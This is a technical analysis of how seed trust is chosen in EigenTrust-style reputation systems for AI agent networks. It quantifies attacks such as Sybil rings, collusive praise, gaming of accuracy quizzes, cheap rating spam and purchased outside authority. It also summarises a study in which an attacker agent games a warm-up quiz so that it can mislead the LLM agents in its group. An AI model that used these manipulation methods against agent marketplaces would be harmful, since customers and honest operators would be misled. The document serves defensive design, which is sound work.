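A useful seed is one from which trust can reach many pages. TrustRank estimates this by reversing every link and running ordinary PageRank on the result, a method called inverse PageRank. For agents, each round of the calculation would be:

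new s(i) = (1 − a) × [sum of s(j) ÷ n(j) over all agents j that i has rated] + a ÷ N

Here n(j) is the number of agents that have rated j, and N is the number of agents in the network. An agent scores higher if it rates many others, especially agents that few others have rated and that rate many agents themselves.

In the six-agent network with a = 0.2, agents 1 and 2 tie for first at 0.316, and agent 3 is third at 0.112. An operator with time for two checks would pick agents 1 and 2, and both would pass. The attacker's ring would then hold 0.314 of all trust, the lowest share possible with any seed list at that value of a.

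The method does less well on Gyöngyi and colleagues' seven-page example web, with a budget of three checks and a decay factor of 0.85.

| Page | Inverse PageRank | Expert's verdict | Final trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (good) | 0.08 | not checked | 0 |
| 2 (good) | 0.13 | kept | 0.18 |
| 3 (good) | 0.08 | not checked | 0.12 |
| 4 (good) | 0.10 | kept | 0.15 |
| 5 (bad) | 0.09 | rejected | 0.13 |
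| 6 (bad) | 0.06 | not checked | 0.05 |
| 7 (bad) | 0.02 | not checked | 0.05 |

Page 1 scores zero because no page links to it and it isn't a seed. Page 5 scores 0.13 because page 4, a seed, links to it. The expert had already checked page 5 and judged it bad, yet it outranks two good pages. TrustRank keeps a rejected page off the seed list but otherwise treats it like an unchecked page, so it can still receive trust through links.

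A bigger budget would not fix this. The fourth page on the list, page 1, would pass and become a seed, but it would then score 0.05 while page 5 would still score 0.11. Deleting page 5 from the graph would work much better, because pages 6 and 7 get all their trust through it and would drop to zero. Operators should therefore act on the checks that find bad pages, as well as using the good pages as seeds.

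### Reach or rank

Gyöngyi and colleagues also consider checking the pages with the highest ordinary PageRank. People see those pages first, so a correct verdict on one of them is worth more than one on a page nobody visits. Pages with high PageRank also tend to link to other pages with high PageRank, so these seeds would pass trust to the pages where it matters most. In tests on artificial webs, inverse PageRank was slightly better at finding useful seeds, and the researchers used it from then on.

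The two rules lead to very different choices in the six-agent network. Ordinary PageRank gives agent 5 a score of 0.323 and agent 6 a score of 0.292, so the operator would check the two attackers first and find no seed. The third check would be of agent 4, and with that agent as the only seed, the ring would hold 0.588 of the trust. But if the operator can expel agents that fail, the first two checks end the attack. Checking high-ranking agents is therefore a good way to find attackers to remove, though inverse PageRank is better for choosing seeds.

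Inverse PageRank doesn't always find the seeds that together reach the most pages. In another of the paper's examples, two pages each link to the same three pages, and a third page links to one that no other page links to. With two seeds to choose, inverse PageRank picks the first two pages, although the second links to nothing that the first doesn't. Choosing two purchasing agents that use the same suppliers would waste a seed in the same way.

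Finding the best combination is hard because the value of each seed depends on the others. Gyöngyi and colleagues class the problem as NP-complete, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. A standard shortcut is to repeatedly pick the candidate that reaches the most agents not yet covered. This always reaches at least 63% as many agents as the best possible choice. It also suits an operator who checks candidates one at a time, since the operator can use each result when choosing the next candidate. Gyöngyi and colleagues suggest choosing seeds in stages like this but leave it to future work.

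Operators don't always want seeds with wide reach. A seed splits its trust among the pages it links to, so a page gets more trust from a seed with one link than from a seed with three.

A more serious weakness is that agents control their own ratings of others. If agent 6 also rates agents 1 to 4, its inverse PageRank rises from 0.069, the lowest in the network, to 0.296, the highest. Agent 5 comes second, and agents 1 and 2 fall to last place. Each rating costs $0.0027 in fees on Base, so an attacker could rate every registered agent there for about $138. This would put the attacker's agent at the front of the queue and use up checks, but it would not make the agent a seed.

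### The AltaVista study

Spammers had already produced this effect on the web, though perhaps not on purpose. Gyöngyi and colleagues ran inverse PageRank on 31,003,946 sites that the search engine AltaVista had crawled by August 2003, and found that many of the highest-ranked sites were spam. Some spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a large catalogue of links, so their sites linked to an enormous number of others.

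The researchers took the top 25,000 sites and dropped every one that no major web directory listed, which left about 7,900. A sample of the dropped sites contained very few reputable ones. They then checked the top 1,250 by hand and kept 178. Each site had to be free of spam and controlled by a clearly identifiable organisation, such as a university, company or government body. They required an identifiable organisation because sites controlled by one were less likely to deteriorate soon after the check.

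The directories' editors had already done much of the vetting by looking at the sites. Agent networks have no obvious equivalent. An operator on Base could start with the roughly 7,600 agents (15%) that have a valid registration file declaring a service. However, owners write those files themselves, so this filter would remove abandoned registrations but not competent attackers.

To test the resulting scores, the researchers divided the sites into 20 groups by PageRank, as Wu and colleagues later did for Topical TrustRank. The first group had 86 sites and the last had 5 million. They drew 50 sites at random from each group, which gave them far more high-ranking sites than a simple random sample would have. Of these 1,000 sites, 748 were usable, including 135 that were spam. Most of the other 252 were empty, defunct or duplicates of other sites.

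They then made TrustRank groups of the same sizes. The top five TrustRank groups contained almost no spam, whereas almost 20% of the usable sites in the second PageRank group were spam. TrustRank moved the spam sites in that PageRank group down by seven groups on average, while good sites mostly stayed where they were.

TrustRank was much less effective further down the ranking. Among the sampled sites in the top ten TrustRank groups, 86% were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample. Those ten groups held only 55% of the good sites, and the figures imply that they also held about 55 of the 135 spam sites. Seeds chosen this way would help a lot if a customer hires only from the very top of a ranking, but much less if the customer wants a cheap, lesser-known agent.

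The paper's first author judged both the seeds and the test sites, because the researchers couldn't find a search-engine expert with several weeks to spare. He had watched such experts at work and tried to apply their methods. Still, if he was too lenient towards one kind of site, this would have affected both the seed list and the test, making the results look better than they should. He also couldn't classify 43 of the sampled sites, mostly East Asian ones without English translations. A checker with the same limits would tend to leave whole communities without seeds.

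### Using checks that others have made

*Larger is Better* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) identifies another drawback of a list of 178 seeds. In every round, each seed receives an equal share of the restart, regardless of which sites link to it. When there are few seeds, the shares are large and the seeds fill the top of the ranking. On 358,245 mostly Chinese sites, 100 randomly chosen seeds took an average of 95.5 of the top 100 places. That number fell to about 49 with 800 seeds and reached its lowest, 15, with 3,200.

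The same would happen on Base. With 100 equally weighted seeds and a = 0.2, every seed would score at least 0.002, about 100 times the average. Customers who hired from the top of that ranking would learn little more than they could from the seed list.

Jiang and colleagues' rule is to use enough seeds that each one's share of the restart is smaller than the score of a site ranked some way below the results people care about. If people look at the top 100 and the 1,000th site scores 0.00004, then with a = 0.15 the ranking needs more than 3,750 seeds (0.15 ÷ 0.00004). At the rate of seeds found per check in the AltaVista study, finding that many would take more than 26,000 checks.

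Their alternative was to make every .gov and .edu site a seed without looking at any of them. They compared this list with a small hand-picked one, using a test modelled on the AltaVista study. The automatic list pushed spam sites down further, by at least 5.8 groups on average, and the two lists treated good sites about the same. But the lists also differed in the kinds of sites they contained, so the test doesn't show that size made the difference. Someone had also already checked the .gov and .edu sites, because normally only governments and educational institutions can register such names. The agents of licensed banks or accredited hospitals might serve as a similar list.

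A reputable institution can still host untrustworthy content, though. In *Scalable Anti-TrustRank with Qualified Site-level Seeds for Link-based Web Spam Detection*, Whang, Jung and colleagues (2020) studied web graphs from Naver, South Korea's most popular search engine. In one graph, only 0.06% of the links from normal pages led to spam pages, but 24% of the links from normal sites led to spam sites, which was more than if the labels had been random. Most of the difference came from spam pages that outsiders had posted on normal sites or added by hacking them.

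Checking a company once and then making all its agents seeds is risky. Seed methods need the good to be isolated from the bad. This held for web pages but not for whole websites, and a company that runs hundreds of agents is more like a website than a page.

Ten experts took about three months to label the two Naver graphs, which had roughly 58,000 and 59,000 sites, with senior engineers cross-checking the labels. They saved time by judging whole sites, because they could identify a spam site from a few pages. Confirming that a site was normal took longer, since some of its pages might still be spam. Agents also take longer to approve than to reject, because one fraudulent job is enough to reject a candidate, while approval requires a much longer record of good work.

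Whang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which sites were spam, so that people could check the likeliest ones first. They wanted bad seeds for Anti-TrustRank, which starts from known spam and passes distrust backwards to the pages that link to it. Anti-TrustRank found more spam pages with their seeds than with seeds chosen by competing methods. An operator looking for good seeds could use such a classifier to skip candidates that are likely to be bad, and could use the candidates it rejects as bad seeds for Anti-TrustRank.

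An algorithm can also expand a small seed list. In *Automatic seed set expansion for trust propagation based anti-spam algorithms* (2013), Zhang, Liang and colleagues add a page to the seeds when enough trustworthy pages link to it. They report that a suitable threshold brings the chance of adding a spam page close to zero, and that the longer list significantly improved TrustRank on a collection of British web pages.

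Adding an honest agent to the seeds can still do harm. Suppose agents 1 and 2 are the seeds in the six-agent network and the rule requires two recommendations. Agent 3 is honest and qualifies, but it is closer to the attack edge than they are, so making it an equal seed raises the ring's share from 0.314 to 0.366.

### What there is to check in an agent

A person can judge most websites by reading them, but has to see an agent work to judge it. The agent may work differently for a checker than for a client. Its output can also vary between runs of the same job, so a check needs repeated trials.

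Test tasks are the most familiar part of such a check. *AgentDID* (2026), a proposal for agent identity, includes a sample credential with a score of 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a set of standard agent tasks. The individual scores range from 0.68 for operating a computer to 0.89 for lateral thinking, so the overall score would mislead someone who needed only one of those skills. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that certification should also establish whether the agent stayed within its authorised limits and left a record that people can review. It proposes certifying agents for each task separately, so an agent certified to compare products would need another certification to pay for them.

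A checker also needs to know who runs the agent, because a known operator has something to lose. The AltaVista study's requirement of an identifiable organisation serves the same purpose. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a registry that would let a customer verify an agent's signed credential in milliseconds, much as a browser checks a website's certificate. The credential would not show that the agent is honest, just as a fraudulent website can hold a valid certificate because the certificate confirms only whose site it is.

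Neither check tests how well a seed rates others, which is what matters most. Agent 4 could pass both. An operator could start by reading the candidate's past ratings and checking some of the agents it has endorsed. The operator could also arrange for the candidate to hire agents that deliver deliberately flawed work, and see whether the candidate notices.

That test needs many trials. A candidate that approves 5% of bad jobs has a 36% chance of rejecting all the bad jobs in 20 trials. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the operator would need 59 trials without a miss. Checking a website doesn't require these trials, but an operator who skips them for an agent would be assuming that good workers are good judges.

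A check on a seed agent may stop being valid when the agent changes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes certificates that limit how independently an agent may act. Each certificate applies to a specific model, prompts, tools and working environment, and a change to any of these can invalidate it. The developer would then apply again, with a faster review if the change was minor. A seed list could similarly suspend a seed's advance trust until someone has reviewed the change.

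### Certification so far

Little of the infrastructure for choosing and checking seed agents exists yet. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no digital identity framework verifies an AI agent or ties its conduct to the authority of the person it acts for. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) notes that no formal protocol exists for issuing, renewing, suspending and revoking agents' certificates. *AgentHub* (2025), a design for a public registry, left validation and signature checks to a roadmap for 2026.

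The most developed practice is certification under AIUC-1, a commercial standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against the standard, describes the process. AIUC identifies gaps in the applicant's policies and safeguards, helps to close them, and tests the agent for faults such as leaking data, inventing facts and misusing tools. An independent auditor then decides whether the agent meets the standard. Certification takes most organisations four to eight weeks. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, a public entry for a sales-coaching product, maintaining certification involves adversarial tests every quarter and a review of the controls every year.

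This is far more thorough than reading a website, and a certified agent would be a sensible candidate for a seed list. But AIUC helps applicants prepare for tests that it then runs itself, and Schellman sells the audits, so Schellman's account of their value isn't independent. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and harm to society, but not how well an agent judges other agents, so an operator would still have to test that separately.

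### Trust from measured accuracy

An approach that takes less work is to set initial trust with a quiz. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) tested this on groups of four to eight agents that discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. In each group, one attacker argued for a wrong answer. Before the discussions, every agent answered ten warm-up questions, and its trust score was the square of its accuracy. An agent with eight correct answers got 0.8² = 0.64. The system attached these scores to the agents' messages and told the others to follow the most trusted agents.

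Ten questions give only a rough measure. An agent that is right 80% of the time will often get seven or nine correct, which would make its trust 0.49 or 0.81.

The researchers counted how often the attacker got an agent to change a right answer to a wrong one. They also tested an attacker that knew which questions were the warm-up and answered those correctly.

| Model | No trust scores | Warm-up, ordinary attacker | Warm-up, attacker that games it | Warm-up and later checks, attacker that games it |
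|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The warm-up worked well against an attacker that didn't prepare for it. When the attacker did prepare, the warm-up was far worse than having no trust scores, because the system then directed honest agents to believe the attacker. Adding checks on a random 20% of the later questions undid much of the damage, although the attacker still did better against three of the five models than it had without trust scores. Abedini and colleagues call this a worst case, since a real attacker might not recognise the warm-up. A seed list that nobody revisits still has the same weakness as the frozen scores, whether people or a quiz produced it.

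Random checks need questions with known answers, which are easy to find for a quiz but much harder for real jobs. An operator could occasionally give a seed an invoice that somebody has already transcribed by hand, mixed in with its real work, but the operator has no answer key for a negotiation or legal advice.

Accuracy also can't replace human checks in an open network, because an attacker can copy an accurate agent. Each group in the experiment had one attacker, but an attacker on a public registry could run 1,000 copies of a competent model. Every copy would pass the quiz and earn its own advance trust. A person who checked who operated the copies might find that they all had the same operator.

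## Uniform, stake-based and topic-based alternatives to a fixed seed list

Many operators will never pay for checks like these. They still need some way to fill EigenTrust's seed vector without a human list, because the restart has to send trust somewhere. Designers have tried giving every agent an equal share, or basing shares on high scores, money, records in related kinds of work, or an agent's own publications. An attacker can acquire all of these, though some take much more money or effort than others.

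### Equal trust for everyone

Karma3 Labs' *Seed Trust & Confidence* documents EigenTrust software in which an operator names some trusted peers and sets a "seed confidence", a percentage that acts as the restart probability. If the operator names nobody, each of the n peers gets 1/n of the trust assigned in advance. The documentation calls this "less Sybil resistant", which understates the weakness.

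The six-agent network shows why. In the last column, the attacker has also registered ten more identities, which give all their trust to agent 5. The restart probability is 0.2 throughout.

| Agent | Agent 1 as only seed | Equal advance trust | Equal, with ten more fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.238 | 0.056 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.056 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.196 | 0.134 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.157 | 0.141 | 0.053 |
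| 5 (attacker) | 0.174 | 0.323 | 0.399 |
| 6 (attacker) | 0.139 | 0.292 | 0.332 |
| Ten more fakes | | | 0.125 |
| Attacker's total | 0.314 | 0.614 | 0.855 |

The ring's share of trust almost doubles even if the attacker does nothing new, because two of the six equal shares now go directly to the ring. Each identity the attacker adds receives another share, and 100 more fakes would raise the ring's total to 0.978. With agent 1 as the only seed, the same 100 fakes would leave the total at 0.314.

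The attacker doesn't need agent 4's good rating. A ring that exchanges no ratings with the rest of the network holds a share of trust equal to its share of the identities, so agents 5 and 6 would still have a third of all trust. Somebody who doubled the number of agents registered on Base would have half, as in the copying argument. Raising the restart probability *a* doesn't change this, because the ring gets the same share of every restart. An operator who fills the seed vector uniformly therefore loses the main control that earlier sections relied on.

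Zhang and colleagues, whose design for agent networks includes a version of EigenTrust, simulated a single market in which a malicious group praised its own members. The attack success rate was 0.039 with fixed honest seeds, 0.141 when customers ignored reputation and picked at random, and 0.230 under the uniform rule, which gives every agent equal trust in advance. The uniform rule did worse than random choice because it steered customers towards the colluders. The simulation was only a check that the researchers' baseline worked properly. It left out attackers who replace their identities with fresh ones, so it probably makes the uniform rule look better than it is.

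The Stellar Community Fund, a grant programme, lets its users assign trust to one another and computes a bonus from it using PageRank with "uniform seeding across the trust graph". The fund chose this method for a proof of concept because it was familiar and simple. It rescales the resulting scores so that the lowest becomes zero and the highest becomes the maximum. In the six-agent network, agent 5 would get the maximum and agents 1 and 2 would get zero.

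Nookplot, a network for AI agents, also uses PageRank, with a damping factor of 0.85. Its documentation gives 1/N as the typical score of a "new or moderately connected" agent and sets a minimum score of 0.001 for influence. If the restart is uniform, as in standard PageRank, someone could register two identities that rate only each other, and in a network of 1,000 agents both would score at least 0.001.

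Equal shares of advance trust are reasonable when somebody controls who joins. If one company registers every agent in its own network, registration is a human check, and the uniform vector is a seed list that contains every agent. The protection is then only as good as the admission process. An open registry has no such human check, so anyone can gain more advance trust by registering another name.

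### Uniform shares inside a seeded system

Even if an operator chooses seeds carefully, the rule for agents that have rated nobody can still distribute trust uniformly. EigenTrust sends these agents' trust back to the seeds. A developer who writes as mdproctor implemented EigenTrust for networks of a few dozen agents and replaced this rule, thinking it was a bug.

The test case had three agents. A trusts B, B trusts C, and C has rated nobody, so C's trust goes back to A, the only seed. The developer traced the calculation for eight rounds, saw the scores oscillate around the loop, and concluded that they would never settle.

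The scores do settle, but too slowly to see in eight rounds. Starting from the seed with a = 0.15, A's score peaks every third round, at 1, 0.76, 0.62 and 0.53, as it approaches 0.389. The final order is A, B, C, and Gleich's bound guarantees a total error below 0.001 within 47 rounds.

The replacement divides the trust of an agent with no positive ratings equally among all agents. In the seven-agent network, where agent 7 rates nobody, this raises the ring's share of trust from 0.258 to 0.340, even though agent 1 is still the only seed. If the attacker keeps registering identities, those identities eventually collect nearly all the trust agent 7 passes on, and the attacker's share approaches 0.435.

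The developer's software also leaves the list of trusted agents empty by default. These defaults may be harmless in a company's internal network but would be dangerous in an open one.

### Promoting the agents with the highest scores

Another option is to keep a short list of seeds chosen by people and add agents that have earned good scores. HonestPeer, a variant of EigenTrust that Heba Kurdi published in 2015, relies less on the original seeds because it selects highly reputed peers during the calculation and gives them a similar role. This has some appeal because the original seeds may leave or become inactive, and an agent with a long record of good work seems a good replacement.

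But the scores depend on the seeds. Suppose an operator starts with agent 1 and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring agent that isn't yet a seed, weighting all seeds equally.

| Current seeds | Ring's share of trust | Next agent to become a seed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.314 | 3, with 0.196 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.392 | 5, with 0.218 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 0.595 | 6, with 0.264 |
| 1, 3, 5 and 6 | 0.696 | |

Agent 3 is honest, but it is closer to the attack edge than agent 1, so promoting it raises agent 5's score from 0.174 to 0.218. Agent 5, already the runner-up, becomes the next seed and then brings in its accomplice. A higher restart probability only delays this. At a = 0.5, the rule promotes agents 3 and 4 before agent 5.

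A human check before each promotion would stop the sequence at agent 5, if the checker recognised that agent as an attacker. Without this check, the original list is the only human judgement in the system, and each promotion reduces its influence. An attacker needs to reach the top of the ranking only once. After that, the advance trust helps keep it there, although it must still do enough good work to keep the ratings that put it on the list.

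### Advance trust in proportion to money

A stake is a deposit that an agent's operator locks up and can lose for misconduct. If advance trust is proportional to stake, an operator who splits $1,000 among 1,000 identities gets the same total advance trust as one who puts it all behind a single identity. Creating Sybil identities therefore no longer gives the advantage it does under the uniform rule.

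It also lets agents buy advance trust. Suppose agent 1 deposits $900, the attacker deposits $100, and nobody else deposits. The ring then holds 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.314 = 0.382 of all trust. If the two deposits were equal, the ring would hold 0.657.

A deposit costs an attacker little if they get it back. In a network where honest operators have locked up $1 million, an attacker who adds $500,000 controls a third of the advance trust. If that money could otherwise earn 5% a year, holding this influence for a month costs the attacker about $2,080 in lost earnings. The attack becomes expensive only when the network confiscates stakes from agents that misbehave, which designers call slashing.

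Zhang and colleagues require a stake large enough that the part the network can confiscate is at least as much as an attacker could gain from one attack. If an attack could bring in $10,000 and the network confiscates half the stake, the stake must be at least $20,000.

This assumes that the network always catches the attacker. If it can prove only a quarter of attacks, the expected penalty is a quarter as large, and the minimum deposit rises to $80,000. An honest operator with one small invoice-reading agent may not have $80,000 to lock up. A large deposit gives some reason to expect good behaviour, because the operator has money to lose, but it doesn't show how well the operator's agent judges other agents. People no longer choose the seeds directly, but they still have to decide whose deposits to accept.

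### MG-EigenTrust's formula

Zhang and colleagues combine stake with reputation from other kinds of work. Their method, MG-EigenTrust, runs a separate EigenTrust calculation for each topic. Topical TrustRank also gave each topic its own seeds, but people had sorted those seeds. Here a formula produces them, and it recalculates the seed vector as scores change. For agent i in topic g, the raw advance trust is:

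η × stake(i) + (1 − η) × [sum of ω(g, h) × b(i, h) × t(i, h) over all other topics h] × exp(−β × Var(i))

Dividing by the total over all agents gives the seed vector for the topic. The symbols mean:

- η sets the balance between stake and reputation.
- ω(g, h) is the similarity between topics g and h.
- b(i, h) is 1 if agent i's record in topic h may count in topic g, and 0 otherwise.
- t(i, h) is the agent's trust score in topic h.
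- Var(i) is the variance of the agent's scores across topics, and β sets how heavily the formula penalises it.

Suppose an agent scores 0.05 in both code generation and creative writing and now wants work reviewing code. If code generation has a similarity of 0.8 to code review and creative writing has a similarity of 0.1, they contribute 0.040 and 0.005 to the agent's code review score. A good record of writing code therefore counts as evidence that the agent can review it, while creative writing adds little.

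The last factor is meant to penalize agents that behave well in some topics and badly in others. As written, it applies only to the reputation part, so an agent with a large stake keeps the advance trust it gets from that stake, however uneven its conduct. The penalty may also be very weak. In a topic with 100 agents, the average score is 0.01. An agent with ten times the average in one topic and zero in four others has a variance of only 0.0016, so β would have to be about 430 to halve its reputation part, unless the scores are rescaled first. A β that high would equally penalize an honest specialist that had worked in only one topic.

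Because the scores now help set the seed vector, the usual proof that they settle is no longer enough. Zhang and colleagues show that they still settle if any change in the scores produces a smaller change in the seed vector. If that change is at most half as large and a = 0.2, each round removes at least 10% of the error instead of 20%, and getting within 0.001 takes about 66 rounds instead of 31. Making the highest-scoring agent a seed breaks this condition, because a tiny change in scores can replace one seed with another.

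### What the simulation tested

The simulated network had 100 agents and five topics: code generation, code review and security, software operations, data analysis, and creative writing. A customer chose among eight candidates for each job. Zhang and colleagues repeated the simulation with different "random seeds", which are starting values for a random-number generator and are unrelated to trusted seed agents. They tested every method with the same requests, candidates and quality of service.

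The attackers first did good work in code generation and praised one another. They then moved to code review, where they did bad work. Spies helped transfer their reputation to code review, and new fake identities joined them there.

| Method | Source of advance trust | Attack success rate | Attackers' return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | none | 0.218 | 3.35 |
| One EigenTrust graph for all topics | fixed honest seeds | 0.376 | 6.52 |
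| Separate EigenTrust graph per topic | fixed honest seeds | 0.216 | 3.32 |
| MG-EigenTrust | formula | 0.029 | −0.80 |
| MG-EigenTrust without slashing | formula | 0.333 | 5.66 |

The return is the attackers' profit relative to their spending, which includes stake only if the network destroyed it. Including frozen stake as well lowers MG-EigenTrust's return to −0.92.

Fixed seeds did badly in the single graph because trust earned by writing code counted fully as trust in reviewing it. Five honest seeds could not correct this weakness of a general-purpose score. Separate graphs for each topic prevented the transfer but did no better than picking at random. Zhang and colleagues point out that the separate graphs had no way to turn evidence of fraud into punishment. Random choice had none either, so this doesn't explain why ratings within the topic helped so little.

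The last row matters most for anyone who wants to replace human-chosen seeds. Without slashing, more attacks succeeded under the formula than under random choice, and about 50% more than under separate graphs with fixed seeds. Removing either the topic similarities or the penalty for uneven scores made little difference, leaving the success rate at about 0.029. Zhang and colleagues reasonably say that a move between less similar topics would test them better, but on this evidence nearly all of the improvement came from slashing.

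The simulation didn't include fixed seeds with the same slashing penalty, which is the comparison an operator needs. A human list plus slashing might beat the formula. However, the simulation made the fixed seeds honest by definition, which assumes that the human list is vetted perfectly and at no cost.

The formula helped honest agents entering a new topic. Their average starting score was 0.0146, compared with 0.0019 in the separate graphs, because their good work in other topics counted towards it. Attackers raise their starting scores in the same way, and the formula scores them like honest agents until their bad work starts.

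In its simulation, MG-EigenTrust also gave agents a "floor" of advance trust that the formula doesn't include. If this is a minimum for everybody, it partly restores the uniform rule. Reserving 10% of the seed vector for equal shares and giving the rest to agent 1 would let an attacker with unlimited identities raise its share of trust in the six-agent network from 0.314 to at most 0.382. That increase may be acceptable in exchange for helping newcomers, but creating so many identities would also shrink each honest newcomer's floor to almost nothing.

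### Where the fraud evidence comes from

In the simulation, bad service in the second topic automatically produced a verified proof of fraud. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the chance of a proof to 25%, the attack success rate rose to 0.087 and the attackers made a small profit, with a return of 0.09. At 50%, the attackers lost 0.52 for each unit they spent. Slashing can therefore work when some fraud goes unproven, as long as a large share of it is proven.

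Some offences, such as signing two contradictory statements, are easy to prove because anyone can check the signatures. A bad code review is much harder to judge, because a reviewer who overlooks a security flaw may be dishonest, careless or unlucky. The paper's method for binding an agent's identity to its code could show which program did the review, but not whether the review was good. For most jobs a person or another trusted agent would have to decide, and the network would then depend on how those judges were chosen.

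MG-EigenTrust detected 95% of attackers, but it had an alarming false-positive rate of 0.549. If 20 of the 100 agents were attackers, it would flag 19 of them along with 44 of the 80 honest agents, so about 70% of the flagged agents would be honest. If every proof were sound, honest agents should rarely be flagged. The threshold must also be responding to something else, perhaps the uneven reputation across topics that the paper lists as another ground for slashing.

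Zhang and colleagues say this isn't ready for deployment and would need better thresholds, a way to appeal, and human or institutional oversight for serious penalties. An operator might then spend what it saved by not checking 200 seeds on hearing appeals. Honest operators would also hesitate to deposit money that was more likely than not to be flagged, which would leave the attackers with a larger share of the stake.

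### Advance trust from an agent's own content

*TrustFlow* takes the advance trust from what an agent publishes and from its standing outside the network. It gives each agent a list of 384 numbers, called a vector, whose direction represents the agent's fields of expertise and whose length represents how much trust it has. Each interaction also has a vector for its subject, so a medical job mainly passes on medical trust. In this reference's notation, the update is:

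new R(j) = (1 − a) × [trust passed on by the agents that dealt with j] + a × T(j) + C(j)

T(j) comes from agent j's public content, weighted by its engagement and a quality score. C(j) represents outside authority, such as the standing of the agent's web domain, its reputation on other platforms, or endorsements from a curator.

The restart probability, a, multiplies T but not C. In the long run, one unit of outside authority can therefore add 1/a times as much trust as one unit of content, or 6.7 times at the paper's setting of a = 0.15. An attacker would gain far more trust by buying a lapsed domain that reputable sites still link to than by improving its profile.

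Content is even cheaper to produce, because a language model can write a convincing professional profile for almost no money. EigenTrust's seed vector always sums to 1, so new seeds have to share a fixed amount of advance trust. *TrustFlow* has no fixed total, so 1,000 fake agents with 1,000 profiles add 1,000 portions of it. The engagement and quality weights are the main obstacle to this attack, and their strength depends on how hard it is to fake an audience. Human judgement still enters mainly through the curators' endorsements and, indirectly, through the outside reputations.

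*TrustFlow* argues that a group of fake agents can't gain more trust than a limit set by its own content and outside authority. This is true only if nobody outside the group rates its members. In the six-agent network with agent 1 as the seed, the ring has no advance trust, so its limit would be zero, but its trust is 0.314 because agent 4 rated agent 5.

### The 50-agent test

The test of *TrustFlow* used 50 agents, two of them malicious, in eight fields. The agents were linked by 70 interactions with known subjects and 612 with hidden content, and the hidden ones counted for less. Ten search queries each returned five agents. The best version had a precision of 78%, meaning that 39 of the 50 results belonged to the right field.

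| Attack | Precision |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Two finance agents boost each other and contact popular agents in other fields | 78% |
| Two medical agents do the same within medicine | 74% |
| An attacker passes trust through a clean intermediary to a popular agent | 78% |
| Five finance agents rate one another in a loop | 80% |

The largest loss was four percentage points, or two results out of 50. But precision counts an attacker as a correct result if it works in the right field. If the five finance agents had taken all five places for a finance query, that query would have scored 100%. The two-point rise in the last row therefore doesn't show whether the attack succeeded or failed completely. Measuring the attackers' gain would require their scores or positions before and after each attack.

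The attacks were also easy to resist, because none of them included a good rating from an honest agent to an attacker. In the first three, attackers rated other agents, which sends trust away from the attackers in any system of this kind. An attacker that does a job well and earns an honest client's recommendation, as agent 5 did, is harder to resist.

*TrustFlow* also reports that its two malicious agents ranked 39th and 42nd out of 50, despite sending 148 of the hidden interactions. These rankings are better evidence than the precision figures, but they measure total trust across all fields. With only about six agents per field, an agent could rank 39th overall and still be among the top five in its own specialty.

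The number of interactions had a larger effect than any of the attacks. Raising the number of interactions with known subjects from 70 to 156 increased precision from 68% to 78%. A young network has few interactions, so trust there would depend mostly on content and outside authority, before anyone has much evidence about whether they predict good service.

Moderators can also flag an agent, which subtracts trust. Flagging the two malicious agents cut their reputations by 60% to 66% and left the ranks of legitimate agents unchanged. The proof that scores converge requires flags to carry less than about 18% of the weight of positive interactions at a = 0.15, so many positive interactions can partly offset a flag. The malicious agents were also known in advance in the test, whereas in a live network somebody would have to find them before flagging them.

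## Attackers who win the trust of seeds and their neighbours

An attacker can gain trust without being on the seed list by doing good work for a seed, or for an agent that a seed has rated, and earning a favourable rating. In the six-agent network, a single rating from agent 4 brought 31% of all trust into the ring.

### What a closed group can hold

Let M be a group of agents that give all their trust to one another, and let T be the sum of their scores. Trust enters M either through the seed vector, which may give its members some advance trust, p(M), or through ratings from outsiders. The trust from outsiders, g, is the sum over all outsiders of each one's score times the share of its local trust that goes to M.

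Once the scores have settled, another round leaves them unchanged, so:

T = (1 − a)(T + g) + a·p(M)

Collecting the T terms on the left and dividing by a gives:

T = p(M) + ((1 − a) ÷ a) × g

The ring has no seed, so p(M) is zero. Agent 4 scores 0.157 and gives half its trust to agent 5, so g is 0.078. With a = 0.2, the multiplier is 4 and T is 0.314, the total found earlier. A higher restart probability would shrink the multiplier, but it would also hurt distant honest agents, as already described.

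The formula doesn't depend on the number of agents in M, so the attacker could register a million Sybil identities and the ring would still hold 0.314, unless an outsider rated one of them or one became a seed. If members of the ring also rated outsiders, some trust would flow out and the ring would hold less than the formula gives for the same g.

Extra identities can still change how the attacker's trust is divided. If agent 5 had no accomplice and rated nobody, its trust would go back to the seed and it would score 0.084. Agent 6 raises that to 0.174 by returning the trust it receives. Further identities that do the same add nothing to agent 5's score. *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* (Traupman, 2007) seems to conflict with this, because its simulated attackers kept gaining as they added Sybil identities, and more than doubled their EigenTrust scores with 50 of them. They probably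 kept gaining because they had also rated honest users, so each new Sybil identity diverted more of the attacker's trust from honest users back to the attacker.

Identities are also disposable. If ten of them replaced agent 6, each would score 0.014. Traupman describes an attack in which each identity cheats people until its reputation suffers and the attacker discards it, while the main account never receives a complaint.

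### Which clients are worth winning

Since Sybil identities can't raise T, the attacker has to raise g by winning attack edges from high-scoring agents. Suppose agent 4 had never rated agent 5 and had given all its trust to agent 3. The table shows how much trust the ring would hold if one honest agent then gave a fifth of its trust to agent 5 and divided the rest in the same proportions as before.

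| Agent that rates the attacker | Its score before the attack | Ring's trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (seed) | 0.238 | 0.183 |
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.073 |
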